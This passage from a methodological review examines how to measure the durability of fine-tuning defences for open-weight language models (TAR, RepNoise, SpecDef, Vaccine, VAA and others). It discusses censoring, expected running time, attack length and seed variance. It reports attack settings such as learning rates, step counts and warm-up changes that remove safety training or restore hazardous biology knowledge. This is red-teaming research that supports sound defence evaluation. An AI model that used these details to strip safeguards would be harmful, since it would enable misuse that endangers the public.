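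The estimate is a valid answer to that question only if a run's tendency to diverge is unrelated to how fast it would have learned. *Importance of competing risks in the analysis of anti-epileptic drug failure* points out that Kaplan–Meier estimates for a single cause of failure are biased when the causes are related. In fine-tuning they are almost certainly related, because a larger update moves the weights further, which can speed up learning but can also ruin the model. The runs that diverge may well be the ones that would have learned fastest, or the ones with the most badly disturbed layers, and the data can't show which.

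The epilepsy study accepts Kaplan–Meier for the time until treatment fails for any reason. The equivalent here is the fourth column of the table, where a run leaves the count whether it succeeds or diverges. That column correctly estimates how long runs last, but it doesn't measure resistance, because it falls quickly both for a model that is easy to attack and for one that collapses immediately.

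### Restricted mean time

Authors who want a single number with steps as its unit can report a restricted mean. It is the average number of steps, up to a stated limit $M$, that a run spends without having reached the target:

$$\mu(M) = \int_0^M \big(1 - \hat{F}(t)\big)\,dt$$

A run that diverges never reaches the target, so it counts for the full $M$ steps and not for the few it lasted. For the ten invented runs and a limit of 500, the area is

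$$40(1) + 20(0.9) + 40(0.8) + 200(0.7) + 200(0.567) \approx 343$$

If every run either reached the target or was followed to the cap, the experimenter can skip the integral and take the ordinary mean, using the crossing step for each success and $M$ for every other run.

By this definition, the published 223 for GradDiff is a valid restricted mean with a limit of 510 steps and only needs to be labelled as one. The 176 for SpecDef is wrong because it counts the two collapsed runs as 10 steps each, when all three runs should count as 510. Likewise, the 10 for SpecDef at α = 10,000 should be 510, while the undefended model's 10 is correct.

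The drawback is that a restricted mean can't exceed its cap. A defence that holds for 600 steps and one that holds for a million both score 510, and so does one that makes the model collapse. Restricted means are also comparable only if they use the same cap, so two papers with different caps have to calculate theirs up to the smaller one.

Another approach replaces the slow-down ratio when some of the defended runs are capped. *Time-To-Inconsistency* applies survival analysis to language models under adversarial attack, with the time until a model becomes inconsistent as the outcome. Among the methods that *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) uses are accelerated failure time models, which assume that a condition stretches or shrinks all times by a common factor. Applied to a defence, that factor is

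$$R = e^{\mu_{\text{defended}} - \mu_{\text{undefended}}}$$

where each $\mu$ is the location of the times on a logarithmic scale. To fit the model, each successful run contributes the probability density at its crossing time, and each capped run contributes the probability of lasting beyond the cap. Capped runs therefore pull the ratio upwards without anyone having to invent a finishing time for them.

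This method requires assuming a shape for the distribution, such as Weibull or log-normal. Three runs are far too few to check that assumption, and diverged runs still need separate treatment. The restricted mean is safer for most current papers because it assumes much less.

### Expected running time

The figures so far don't account for an attacker who tries again after a failure. Researchers in black-box optimisation had to deal with this long ago, because their algorithms search for a function's lowest value by testing points, without seeing the formula, and often get stuck. The COCO platform compares such algorithms by the number of function evaluations they need to reach a target. Hansen and colleagues imagine an algorithm that restarts from scratch after every failure until it succeeds, and estimate the average total number of evaluations it needs.

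If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, there are on average $(1-p)/p$ failures before the success. The expected cost is therefore

$$\mathrm{ERT} = \bar{T}_{\text{success}} + \frac{1-p}{p}\,\bar{T}_{\text{failure}} = \frac{\text{total steps over all runs}}{\text{number of successes}}$$

where the bars mark average lengths. This generalises the calculation for collapsing models in the previous section, where every attempt took the same number of steps. For GradDiff the successful runs averaged 80 steps, the failed run took 510, and $p$ was 2/3:

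$$80 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 510 = \frac{670}{2} = 335$$

Hansen and colleagues simulate restarts by drawing recorded runs at random until they draw a success, then adding up the steps. For GradDiff, the distribution of these totals is skewed, and hardly any are close to the average of 335 steps. Two in three simulated attacks succeed on the first attempt, after about 80 steps, and another two in nine need one restart and take about 590.

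The table shows both measures for six cells from the relearning experiments. One of these is RR at 10⁻⁶, with an entry of 300 ± 181. By the same reasoning as for GradDiff, this entry comes from runs of 510, 200 and 190 steps.

| Model and learning rate | Published mean | Reached target | Diverged | Hit cap | Restricted mean, limit 510 | Expected running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
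| GradDiff, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 223 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 223 | 335 |
| RR, 10⁻⁶ | 300 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 300 | 450 |
| RepNoise, 10⁻⁶ | 510 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 510 | No success in 1,530 steps |
| SpecDef, α = 1,000, 10⁻⁶ | 176 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 510 | No success in 530 steps |
| SpecDef, α = 10,000, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 510 | No success in 30 steps |

The formula is undefined when no run succeeds, as Hansen and colleagues point out. The total number of steps is still worth reporting because it shows how much training the defence withstood. In the last row, that total was 30 steps. More training on those collapsed models would probably have achieved little, but 30 steps is much weaker evidence than RepNoise's 1,530.

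Expected running time also depends on when the experimenter gives up on a run. If GradDiff had been capped at 100 steps, the two successes would have been the same, but the failed run would have taken 100 steps instead of 510, and the expected running time would have been 260/2 = 130 steps instead of 335. Hansen and colleagues consider this dependence a flaw if the stopping rule is an afterthought, but an advantage if the rule is part of the method being tested. Attackers do choose when to abandon a run, so 130 may be closer than 335 to the number of steps a real attack would take, though nobody knows the best time to stop before seeing some runs.

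Hansen and colleagues also warn that when a benchmark imposes the cap and fewer than half the runs succeed, the estimate is likely to be too pessimistic at or beyond the cap. A capped run may have been about to succeed, but the formula treats it as discarded and restarted. When testing a defence, this overestimates how much effort the attack takes. Small numbers of successes can also mislead. In their example, four successes in 15 runs do not differ significantly from none in 15, and three runs can show far less.

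The total has to include failed runs, which are easily lost when a script saves only successful ones. *A practical guide to implementing zero-order-hold interplanetary trajectory legs* (2026) uses the measure to compare ways of planning spacecraft routes, with 128 runs for each, and counts all the work done in failed runs. It also combines two kinds of work, weighting each by the time it takes on the same machine. A fine-tuning experiment could do the same with training steps and measurements, since an attacker who wants to stop at the right moment has to both train and measure.

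Restarting helps only if the new run is a fresh attempt on the same model. This is true for GradDiff, where the seed only shuffled the training data. For SpecDef, the seed also picked the defended layers, so expected running time would average over different defended models instead of measuring how long it takes to attack one of them.

### How training benchmarks score a missed target

Benchmarks that time ordinary training also have runs that never reach the target. AlgoPerf compares training algorithms by how long they take to train several kinds of neural network to a fixed target on the same hardware. In its first competition, described in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), a run that missed the target within its time limit scored infinity. Each algorithm trained each network five times with different seeds and was scored on the median,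 which was finite only if at least three runs reached the target.

On one image-recognition network, only one algorithm achieved a finite score. Three others reached the target at least once, but their remaining repetitions fell just short. This strictness makes sense for a training algorithm, because its users want it to work every time.

An attacker doesn't need most attempts to succeed. If two attacks in five succeeded within 50 steps, the AlgoPerf median would be infinite and the defence would look unbreakable, although an attacker would usually get through after a few attempts. Expected running time suits this purpose better. If the other three attacks each failed after 510 steps, it would be at most 815 steps.

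The final AlgoPerf score measures the share of networks on which an algorithm came within a given factor of the fastest time, over a range of factors. An algorithm that misses the target on a network has an infinite score there and gets no credit for that network. To calculate average speed-ups, Kasimbeg and colleagues replaced each infinite score with the time budget, as a restricted mean does. One algorithm had finite scores on only four of eight networks and still ranked third by average speed-up. They conclude that the penalty for a miss is too weak for the speed-up to mean much. For the same reason, if many runs hit the cap and a paper reports only a mean, an attack would look faster, or a defence weaker, than it is.

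*MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), a benchmark of training speed for hardware and software, requires five or ten runs of each task, drops the fastest and slowest, and averages the rest. This limits the influence of one odd run. With three runs, only the middle one would remain, which is 80 or 90 steps for GradDiff. That describes a typical attack well, but the result leaves out the capped run unless the paper also reports the counts.

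Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), reporting on a later round of AlgoPerf in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, note that infinite scores penalise an algorithm that almost reached the target as heavily as one that made no progress. They made all the targets easier by the same percentage and ranked the algorithms again. With targets 12% easier, a version of the Muon optimiser rose from sixth place to first. The same percentage shortened training much more on some tasks than on others. With targets 10% easier, a baseline algorithm needed about 5% of its original time on predicting advertisement clicks and about 75% on language modelling.

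The capped runs behind RR's mean of 300 steps and GradDiff's mean of 223 differ in this way. RR's run ended at about 58.5% accuracy, four or five questions short of the 60% target, while GradDiff's ended at about 50%. If the target were 12% lower, at 52.8%, RR's run would count as a success and GradDiff's would still fail. The published means count both runs as 510 steps, so a report should give each capped run's final score beside its step count.

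## How long the attack is allowed to run

If no run reaches the target within 500 steps, the experiment shows that the defence lasts for 500 steps against that attack. An attacker with the weights can keep training past the experimenter's limit, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen then. The choice of limit can change the result. Rosati and colleagues tested Deep Ignorance, a model whose developers filtered hazardous biology out of its training data. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, they reported that its three runs took 126 ± 20 steps to pass 60%, and the only multiples of ten that fit that figure are 110, 120 and 150. With a limit of 100 steps, no run would have passed 60%.

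### Doubling the attack

Zloczower and colleagues take their approach from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as images, that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model produce a wrong output. The attacker finds the alteration by making many small adjustments, called iterations. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini and colleagues recommended plotting the attack's success rate against the number of iterations and checking that doubling the iterations does not raise the success rate. If it does, the attack was too short and made the defence look better than it was. They observed that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

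The check needs adapting for fine-tuning. An attacker who alters images usually has to keep the alteration small, so a long attack eventually stops improving. Fine-tuning has no such limit, and Casper and colleagues hold that enough of it undoes any safeguard. Doubling the steps will therefore often raise the score, and the size of the increase is the useful result.

An experimenter can double the length of a fine-tuning attack by letting the run continue or by planning a new run twice as long. These give different results because the learning rate usually follows a schedule stretched over the planned length, so a model halfway through a 1,000-step run has been trained differently from one at the end of a 500-step run. The experimenter also has to decide whether the extra steps use new examples or repeat the old ones.

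### Six defences over three epochs

Zloczower and colleagues studied single long runs. They built six defences into each of four open-weight chat models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. Three of the defences are Vaccine, SDD and CTRAP, described earlier. VAA trains the model to stay safe under small changes to its weights and emphasises the safety examples the model handles worst. SAM-unlearning trains the model to unlearn harmful answers under similar changes. Booster simulates one harmful training step and penalises the model according to how much it learns from that step.

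They then used LoRA to attack every defended model and each original model with the same 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. Each run lasted 3,375 steps in batches of eight, or three passes through the data. They attacked each model at peak learning rates of 10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, for a total of 72 runs on defended models and 12 on the originals, all with the same seed.

The 21 checkpoints fall at steps 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10 and so on up to 3,375, and most come at about 1.5 times the step number of the one before. The curves can therefore distinguish a defence that lasts 20 steps from one that lasts 150. At each checkpoint, a StrongREJECT judge scored the model's answers to 1,000 harmful questions. Capability was the average accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks, with 600 questions in total.

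Zloczower and colleagues expected the defences to erode because each is designed around a limited attacker. Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning, for example, fit a common template:

$$J(\theta) = \lambda\,C(\theta) + \max_{\delta \in \Delta} A(\theta + \delta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights and $\delta$ a disturbance from a bounded set $\Delta$. $A$ is the loss on safe and useful behaviour, $C$ the loss on ordinary tasks, and $\lambda$ sets how much $C$ counts. Training on this loss prepares the model for the worst disturbance in $\Delta$, but not for larger ones, and a long attack can change the weights by more than $\Delta$ allows. Booster and CTRAP simulate a single harmful step, while a real attacker can take thousands. The defender can't solve this by training for longer, because the defence is fixed at release and the attacker chooses the length of the attack afterwards.

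In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the last checkpoint than at release. The rise averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. After three epochs on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference.

Other models gave more varied results. The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate.

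| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | Never exceeded 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine succeeded outright, because the model became both more harmful and more capable. The attack on VAA with Qwen3 also made the model more harmful, but the attacker gained little because the model then scored at about chance.

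VAA on Zephyr is the only clear case of a defence withstanding the attack, and it did so at all three learning rates. But before the attack, the defended Zephyr scored 0.425 on the capability benchmarks, compared with 0.664 for the undefended one. If guessing scores about 0.25, VAA had already removed more than half of the model's above-chance ability.

### How much the 72 runs prove

"More harmful than at release" is a weak criterion. Most of these models scored close to zero at release, so their scores had little room to fall, and a rise of 0.022 counts as much as one of 0.520. A model that went from 0.04 to 0.06 would be one of the 72, though few people would say its defence had failed. The average rise of 0.372 is better evidence. Even the undefended Llama-3.1 reached only 0.528 under this attack, so the average rise is a large part of what the attack could achieve.

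Comparing the defended model with the undefended one is more informative, but the result depends on when the comparison is made. Suppose a defence postpones the rise in harmfulness by 500 steps, and both curves level off by step 2,000. At step 3,375 the two models look the same, although the defence did delay the attack. The final scores on Llama-3.1 therefore show only that the protection did not last. Measuring a delay requires comparing the curves earlier in training. Zloczower and colleagues report that in most defended runs harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over the same range of training as in the undefended model, which suggests that many of the delays were short.

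The results fit the argument about bounded sets, but also the simpler view that enough training undoes any safeguard. The experiment measured harmfulness and capability but not how far the weights had moved. An experimenter could test the argument more directly by checking whether harmfulness starts to rise when the weights leave $\Delta$.

The experiment also covers only six of the fifteen defences that Zloczower and colleagues surveyed, and TAR, RepNoise and SEAM are not among the six. SAM-unlearning was originally designed to remove hazardous biology knowledge, so its result here applies to an adapted version. However, the attack was deliberately simple. It used one dataset and did not exploit how any defence works, so a skilled attacker could probably do more damage in the same number of steps.

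### Step counts read from a long schedule

The early part of such a curve is a misleading guide to how many steps a short attack needs, because it covers the learning-rate warm-up. The learning rate rose from zero over the first 337 steps, which include 15 of the 21 checkpoints. It was zero at the first step, so the first checkpoint is the released model.

Adding up the learning rates gives a rough idea of the effect. During a warm-up of $W$ steps to a peak rate $\eta_{\max}$, the total after $s$ steps is about

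$$\sum_{i=1}^{s} \eta_i \approx \eta_{\max}\,\frac{s^2}{2W}$$

In a complete run of $T$ steps with the same kind of schedule, a short warm-up followed by a gradual fall to zero, the learning rates add up to about $\eta_{\max}T/2$. Setting the two totals equal gives $T \approx s^2/W$. The table applies this formula to four checkpoints.

| Checkpoint in the long run | Total so far, in steps at the peak rate | Complete short run with the same total |
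|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1.6 | 3 steps |
| 104 | 16 | 32 steps |
| 225 | 75 | 150 steps |
| 331 | 162 | 324 steps |

If a defended model first becomes harmful at step 104 of a long run, an attacker who planned a short run might get there in about 32 steps. This is only an estimate, because the sum of the learning rates limits how far the optimiser can move the weights but doesn't determine how far they actually move. Zloczower and colleagues likewise warn that their early checkpoints do not show the least training an attacker would need. After the warm-up, counts from the middle of the curve may instead be too low, because by step 1,057 the long run's learning rates add up to as much as those of a complete run of about 1,700 steps.

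The end of the schedule causes a different problem, because the last 1,083 steps are 32% of the run but contribute only 6% of the summed learning rate. A curve that is flat over this stretch may be flat because training has almost stopped. This matters most for VAA on Zephyr, where continued low harmfulness is the evidence that the defence holds, and these steps add much less to that evidence than you would expect from their number. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that three epochs are also a finite budget, and that they can't say whether VAA would survive a longer attack.

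The new data ran out even earlier, at the end of the first epoch (step 1,125). Later epochs repeated the same examples in the same order, so two thirds of the run tested the effect of more repetition rather than more data.

### Ten thousand steps against filtered training data

The longest attack in this literature was on models trained without most of the hazardous material. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on filtered and unfiltered data. The stronger of their two filters removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of biology keywords, which came to about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and 9% in a final stage.

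They attacked the models by training them on scientific text about hazardous biology for 10,000 steps, with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. This came to 305 million tokens, or two passes through about 80,000 examples. They conclude that the filtered models resisted the attack to the end, more than ten times as long as models with the best defences applied after training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles for the same number of steps did not change the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid the effect of Circuit Breaking (called RR above).

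O'Brien and colleagues present the attacks as curves without a target score, so no single number defines "resisted". The curves are averages of four attacks, two that trained all the weights and two that used LoRA. If one kind of attack worked better, the average would make the model look more resistant than it is, because an attacker would use the better one.

To put their budget in context, they tabulated the longest runs from ten earlier papers' attempts to bring out hazardous biology knowledge through fine-tuning. In four of the ten, no run exceeded 20 steps. The longest earlier run, by Łucki and colleagues, lasted 3,000 steps. Some of the entries are below, together with TAR's.

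| Experiment | Most steps | Largest batch | Most distinct examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 8 | 4 | 15 |
| TAR's developers | 500 | 128 | 54,258 |
| Deeb and Roger | 1,570 | 4 | 628 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 3,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 16 | 80,000 |

Ranking the attacks by training steps gives a different order from ranking them by examples processed. Łucki and colleagues trained for six times as many steps as TAR's developers, but with a batch size of one they processed only 3,000 examples, while TAR's developers may have processed up to 64,000. The 64,000 is an upper limit because each column gives a maximum over all of a paper's experiments, and the largest batch may not belong to the longest run. The run lengths also overstate how long some defences survived, because some attacks succeeded long before the end.

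O'Brien and colleagues ask whether 10,000 steps are enough and say that this is not many in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. Their longest attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour.

They think obtaining good training data may be a bigger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on expert material. They add that nobody knows how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the success of the attack. If data is the main constraint, the number of distinct examples is a better measure of an attack than the number of steps.

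### The same model under a shorter attack

Rosati and colleagues attacked the strongly filtered model with much less data than O'Brien and colleagues used. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the model passed 60% on WMDP-Bio after about 760 questions, less than one pass through the training set. If a question is 100 tokens long, that is about 76,000 tokens, roughly 1/4,000 of the number in O'Brien and colleagues' attack. At 10⁻⁵, the model was still at 47.6% when the runs ended after 510 steps.

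The two papers seem to disagree about the same model, but their experiments differ in almost every setting.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rosati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attack data | Scientific text on hazardous biology | 1,020 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio |
| Longest run | 10,000 steps, two epochs | 510 steps, three epochs |
| Batch size | 16 | 6 |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
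| Weights trained | All in two runs, LoRA in two | All |
| Test questions | Two sets of 868 and 1,076, chosen to limit guessing | 255 held-out questions from WMDP-Bio |
| Measure of success | Curves compared between models | Accuracy above 60% |

Any of these differences could contribute to the gap, and the published results can't separate them. The learning rate is an obvious candidate because a threefold increase changed the outcome in Rosati and colleagues' experiment. They also note that 10⁻⁵ is about the lowest rate at which the unfiltered version of this model learns effectively. The attack may therefore have fallen short at 10⁻⁵ because training was slow in general, not because the model was resistant to learning hazardous knowledge. Attacking the unfiltered version at both rates would settle this, but their table doesn't include that comparison.

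The test questions are another possible explanation. O'Brien and colleagues found that WMDP-Bio is easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three language models that saw only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%. All three guessed 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly this way. O'Brien and colleagues left those questions out of one test set, and in the other they scored each answer separately so that a model could not compare the options.

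Before any attack, the strongly filtered model scored 34.7% on the 868 questions that remained after the first exclusion. Suppose that training on multiple-choice questions taught it only how to spot the right option in the 405 guessable ones, and that it got all of them right. Its overall accuracy would be

$$0.318 \times 1 + 0.682 \times 0.347 \approx 0.555$$

This is a rise of about 15 points that requires no knowledge of biology. The resulting score is still below 60%, so if Rosati and colleagues' 255 test questions contain the same mix, the model must also have improved on the others, to at least 41%. The unfiltered model scores 43.2% on those before any attack. Part of the attacked model's improvement on them could still come from guessing, because a question was excluded only if all three models guessed it. Scoring the attacked model separately on the two groups would show how much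 hazardous knowledge it learned from the 760 questions.

As with the unlearned models, the 60% target is higher than the original model's score. The unfiltered model gets 52.8% on the whole benchmark, so an attack that only undid the filtering would miss the target. An attack might reach it by teaching the model test-taking skills.

### Defenders' claims and outside tests

Defences tend to fail sooner than claimed when other people run the attack. In Casper and colleagues' comparison, the claimed resistance was to thousands of examples, but other people's attacks succeeded within several hundred steps. In a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) gives a lower figure of "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best". O'Brien and colleagues write that attackers can undo existing defences within several hundred steps or fewer. Casper is an author of all three sources, so they are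 not independent, although the two papers cite tests by many other teams.

The contrast mixes examples with steps, so it helps to check it on a single defence, such as TAR. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), the TAR paper, claimed in its first version that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after "thousands of steps of fine-tuning". O'Brien and colleagues list a maximum of 500 steps for the same work, perhaps because they used a later version. Rosati and colleagues brought the published TAR model above 60% on WMDP-Bio in 66 to 126 steps at four of their five learning rates.

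Rosati and colleagues used batches of six, so their 66 steps covered about 400 questions. Their attack used few examples and took far fewer steps than the claimed resistance, so the difference in units can't explain this gap. The explanation has to involve something else, such as the attack data, the learning rate or the target.

The learning rate alone can determine whether a defence appears to hold or to fail quickly. In Rosati and colleagues' harmful fine-tuning experiment, the TAR model reached 58.1% after 2,597 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, just short of the 60% target. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, it passed the target after 46 steps. Someone who reported only the first result could truthfully claim that TAR withstands thousands of steps.

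Even the planned length of that experiment is unclear. Rosati and colleagues describe one epoch on 6,000 examples in batches of six, which would end after 1,000 steps, but the reported run lasted 2,597. That many steps would use up to 15,582 examples, so the experiment must have used more data, or more passes through it, than the description allows. Anyone who repeated the attack at 10⁻⁶ as described would stop at step 1,000.

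## What a few random seeds can show

Two runs of the same attack with the same model, data and learning rate can end differently because training involves random choices. A seed is the number that fixes those choices. Rosati and colleagues ran each attack with three seeds, and Zloczower and colleagues used one. A few seeds are enough to show that an attack can succeed, but failure on all of them is only weak evidence that it can't.

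### What a seed changes

| Random choice | When it happens | Who can repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the defence | Once, before release | The developer |
| Layers that a defence such as SpecDef modifies | Once, before release | The developer |
| Examples selected for the attack data | At the start of each attack | The attacker |
| Order of the attack data | Throughout each attack | The attacker |
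| Starting values of a LoRA adapter | At the start of each attack | The attacker |
| Words the model picks in its answers | At each measurement | Anyone with the model |

LoRA adds pairs of small matrices to a model, and usually one matrix in each pair starts with random values and the other with zeros. Temperature controls how often a model picks a word other than the most likely one, and answers vary only when it is above zero.

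An attacker gets one set of weights and so can't change the first two choices, but can repeat the other four as often as time and money allow.

### Repeated attacks on RepNoise and TAR

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated published attacks on two defences. For RepNoise, they used the developers' model, code, data, settings and harmfulness classifier. Their only change was to shuffle the attack data. The original code never shuffled the data and always picked the most likely next word, so every repeat of the original experiment would have given the same score.

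They ran each attack five times. The published scores lay within the range of the five runs, so nothing was wrong with the original measurements. But at two of the three learning rates, the most harmful run scored almost as high as the undefended model under the same attack.

TAR gave a similar result. The defended model starts near chance on WMDP-Bio. The TAR paper reported that two 1,000-step attacks failed completely and a third reached about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each of the three attacks five times, and the best run of each passed 60%, close to the score of the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The published figures again lay within the range of the five runs.

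They then kept the settings and replaced the developers' training code with the standard trainer from Hugging Face. The two programs differ in small ways, such as which tokens count towards the loss. With the standard trainer, attacks on RepNoise succeeded more consistently and left the model as harmful as the undefended one. Attacks on TAR also became more stable. Five seeds therefore show how much the results of one implementation vary, and another implementation of the same attack may be more effective than any of those five runs.

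Qi and colleagues traced much of TAR's variation to the first few steps, when very large gradients made the loss jump. A longer warm-up, followed by a gradual fall in the learning rate, removed most of the jump, and the attack then succeeded consistently. So large differences between seeds can be a sign that a defence relies on unstable training, which an attacker may be able to stabilise.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which introduced TAR, confirms the effect of data order in an appendix. In a 1,000-step attack run with five different orders, the loss stayed on a plateau for 500 steps in every run, and then the runs diverged. The paper also reports that a Hugging Face component had been replacing the chosen seeds with a default one, so runs assigned different seeds could have had the same data order. An experimenter can detect this by comparing the first few batches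 of two runs.

### What later tests found

The relearning results of Rosati and colleagues depend much less on the seed. At the four higher learning rates, all 12 runs on a RepNoise model passed 60% on WMDP-Bio, after 30 to 40 steps on average. All 12 runs on the TAR model passed too. The seed changed how fast these attacks worked but not whether they did. Qi and colleagues attacked a different RepNoise model, built on Llama-2-7B-Chat and defended against harmful questions in general. Still, the results fit their finding that more effective attacks are also more consistent.

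Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, compared RepNoise with their own defence, BECON, which is meant to make the loss on harmful data nearly flat around the released weights and its curvature very uneven. Their main comparison used one seed, and RepNoise did better under two of the attacks. They repeated those two attacks with three seeds. Each score is the percentage of answers to 699 harmful questions that a classifier judged unsafe, so a lower score means a better defence.

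| Attack | Defence | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 ± 14.84 |
| 20 epochs | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 ± 1.66 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 ± 20.06 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 ± 0.79 |

RepNoise beats BECON only with the first seed, the one used in the main comparison. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that RepNoise is much less stable, and three runs are enough to support that. RepNoise's variance is about 80 times BECON's under the first attack and about 645 times under the second. If the two defences were equally variable and their scores normally distributed, one variance would be at least 39 times the other only 5% of the time.

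Three runs are not enough to show which defence has the lower mean. Under the 20-epoch attack, the means differ by 6.8 points, but the standard error of that difference is 8.6 points.

The first seed also gave a misleading picture of how RepNoise responds to higher learning rates. With that seed, its harmfulness scores at learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ were 10.2, 13.0, 9.6 and 54.5, which suggests that the defence holds up to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and then fails abruptly. With the other two seeds, harmfulness was already above 42% at 5 × 10⁻⁵.

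### Attack seeds and defence seeds

Nguyen and colleagues do not say whether the seeds in this retest changed the training of the defence, the attack or both. RepNoise scored lowest with the first seed under both attacks, as expected if that seed had produced a better-protected model. But the same seed would score lowest both times by chance one time in three.

There is better evidence that RepNoise depends on the defence seed. According to an appendix to *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced the method, a model made with seed 17 withstood three epochs of attack at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵. With seed 7, the defence failed after one epoch at that rate but held at lower ones. The attack code had no randomness, so these seeds presumably changed the training of the defence. The main results all came from seed 42, and the developers gave no averages over seeds because the method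 was so sensitive to its settings.

Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) separated the two kinds of seed more clearly in *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning*. They trained small image classifiers to recognize images, made them forget certain classes, and compared two ways of collecting eleven results. In the first, they ran the unlearning with eleven different seeds, starting from the same trained network each time. In the second, they trained eleven networks with different seeds and ran the unlearning once on each.

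Two of the unlearning methods, SSD and LFSSD, are deterministic, so all eleven repeats on a single network gave the same result. Earlier studies had therefore run them only once. But across the eleven separately trained networks, these two methods varied more than the others, which repeats on a single network could not have shown.

Lanyon and colleagues did not attack the unlearned networks, but their analysis carries over to attacks. Let $Y$ be the result of an attack, such as the final score, and $D$ the defence seed. The total variance splits into two parts:

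$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid D)\big]$$

The total variation in attack results has two parts. The first is the variation in average results between defended models. The second is the variation among attacks on the same model, averaged over models. An experiment that attacks one defended model many times can estimate only the variation among attacks on that model. On average this estimate is lower than the total variation, but it can be higher if attack results on that model vary unusually widely.

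An experimenter can estimate how much results vary with the defence's training seed and how much with the attack seed by training the defence three times and attacking each of the three models three times. Nine runs that change both seeds every time require the same number of attacks but can't separate the two sources of variation.

Whether success depends on the defense seed or the attack seed determines how useful further attempts are. Suppose an experiment changes both seeds every run, and half the runs succeed. Half the defended models might always withstand the attack while the other half never do, in which case trying again is pointless and a released model has a 50% chance of being secure against this attack. The experiment would show the same success rate if every model fell to half of all attempts, but then at least one of ten attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time.

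Which seeds to vary depends on the claim:

| Claim | Seeds to vary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| This released model withstands the attack | Attack seeds only | Qi and colleagues, five attacks per setting on published models |
| This method produces models that withstand the attack | Defence seeds and attack seeds, separately | None of the attack studies above |

Rosati and colleagues' SpecDef runs included both kinds of seed. Zloczower and colleagues used only one seed, so we can't tell whether VAA usually protects Zephyr or whether they got a lucky run, like RepNoise with the first seed above.

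### Variation without any defence

Scores vary even when the model has no added defence and the training data are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca, two ordinary sets of instructions and answers. They trained each model on each dataset with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs, for a total of 100. They got another 50 by training Llama on its own answers to the same instructions.

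Each model received 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly fulfilled 73% of them with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. A paper that compared two mitigations with one run each could easily report a gap of that size as an improvement.

Some of this difference comes from random word choice in the answers rather than from training, because the models answered at a temperature of 0.7. With 440 fixed requests and a score near 78%, word choice adds a standard deviation of at most two percentage points. That would not usually produce a gap of nine points between the highest and lowest of five runs, so the training seed probably contributed. But this was the widest gap among 20 combinations of model, data and epoch, and the widest of 20 would be unusually large even if word choice were the only cause.

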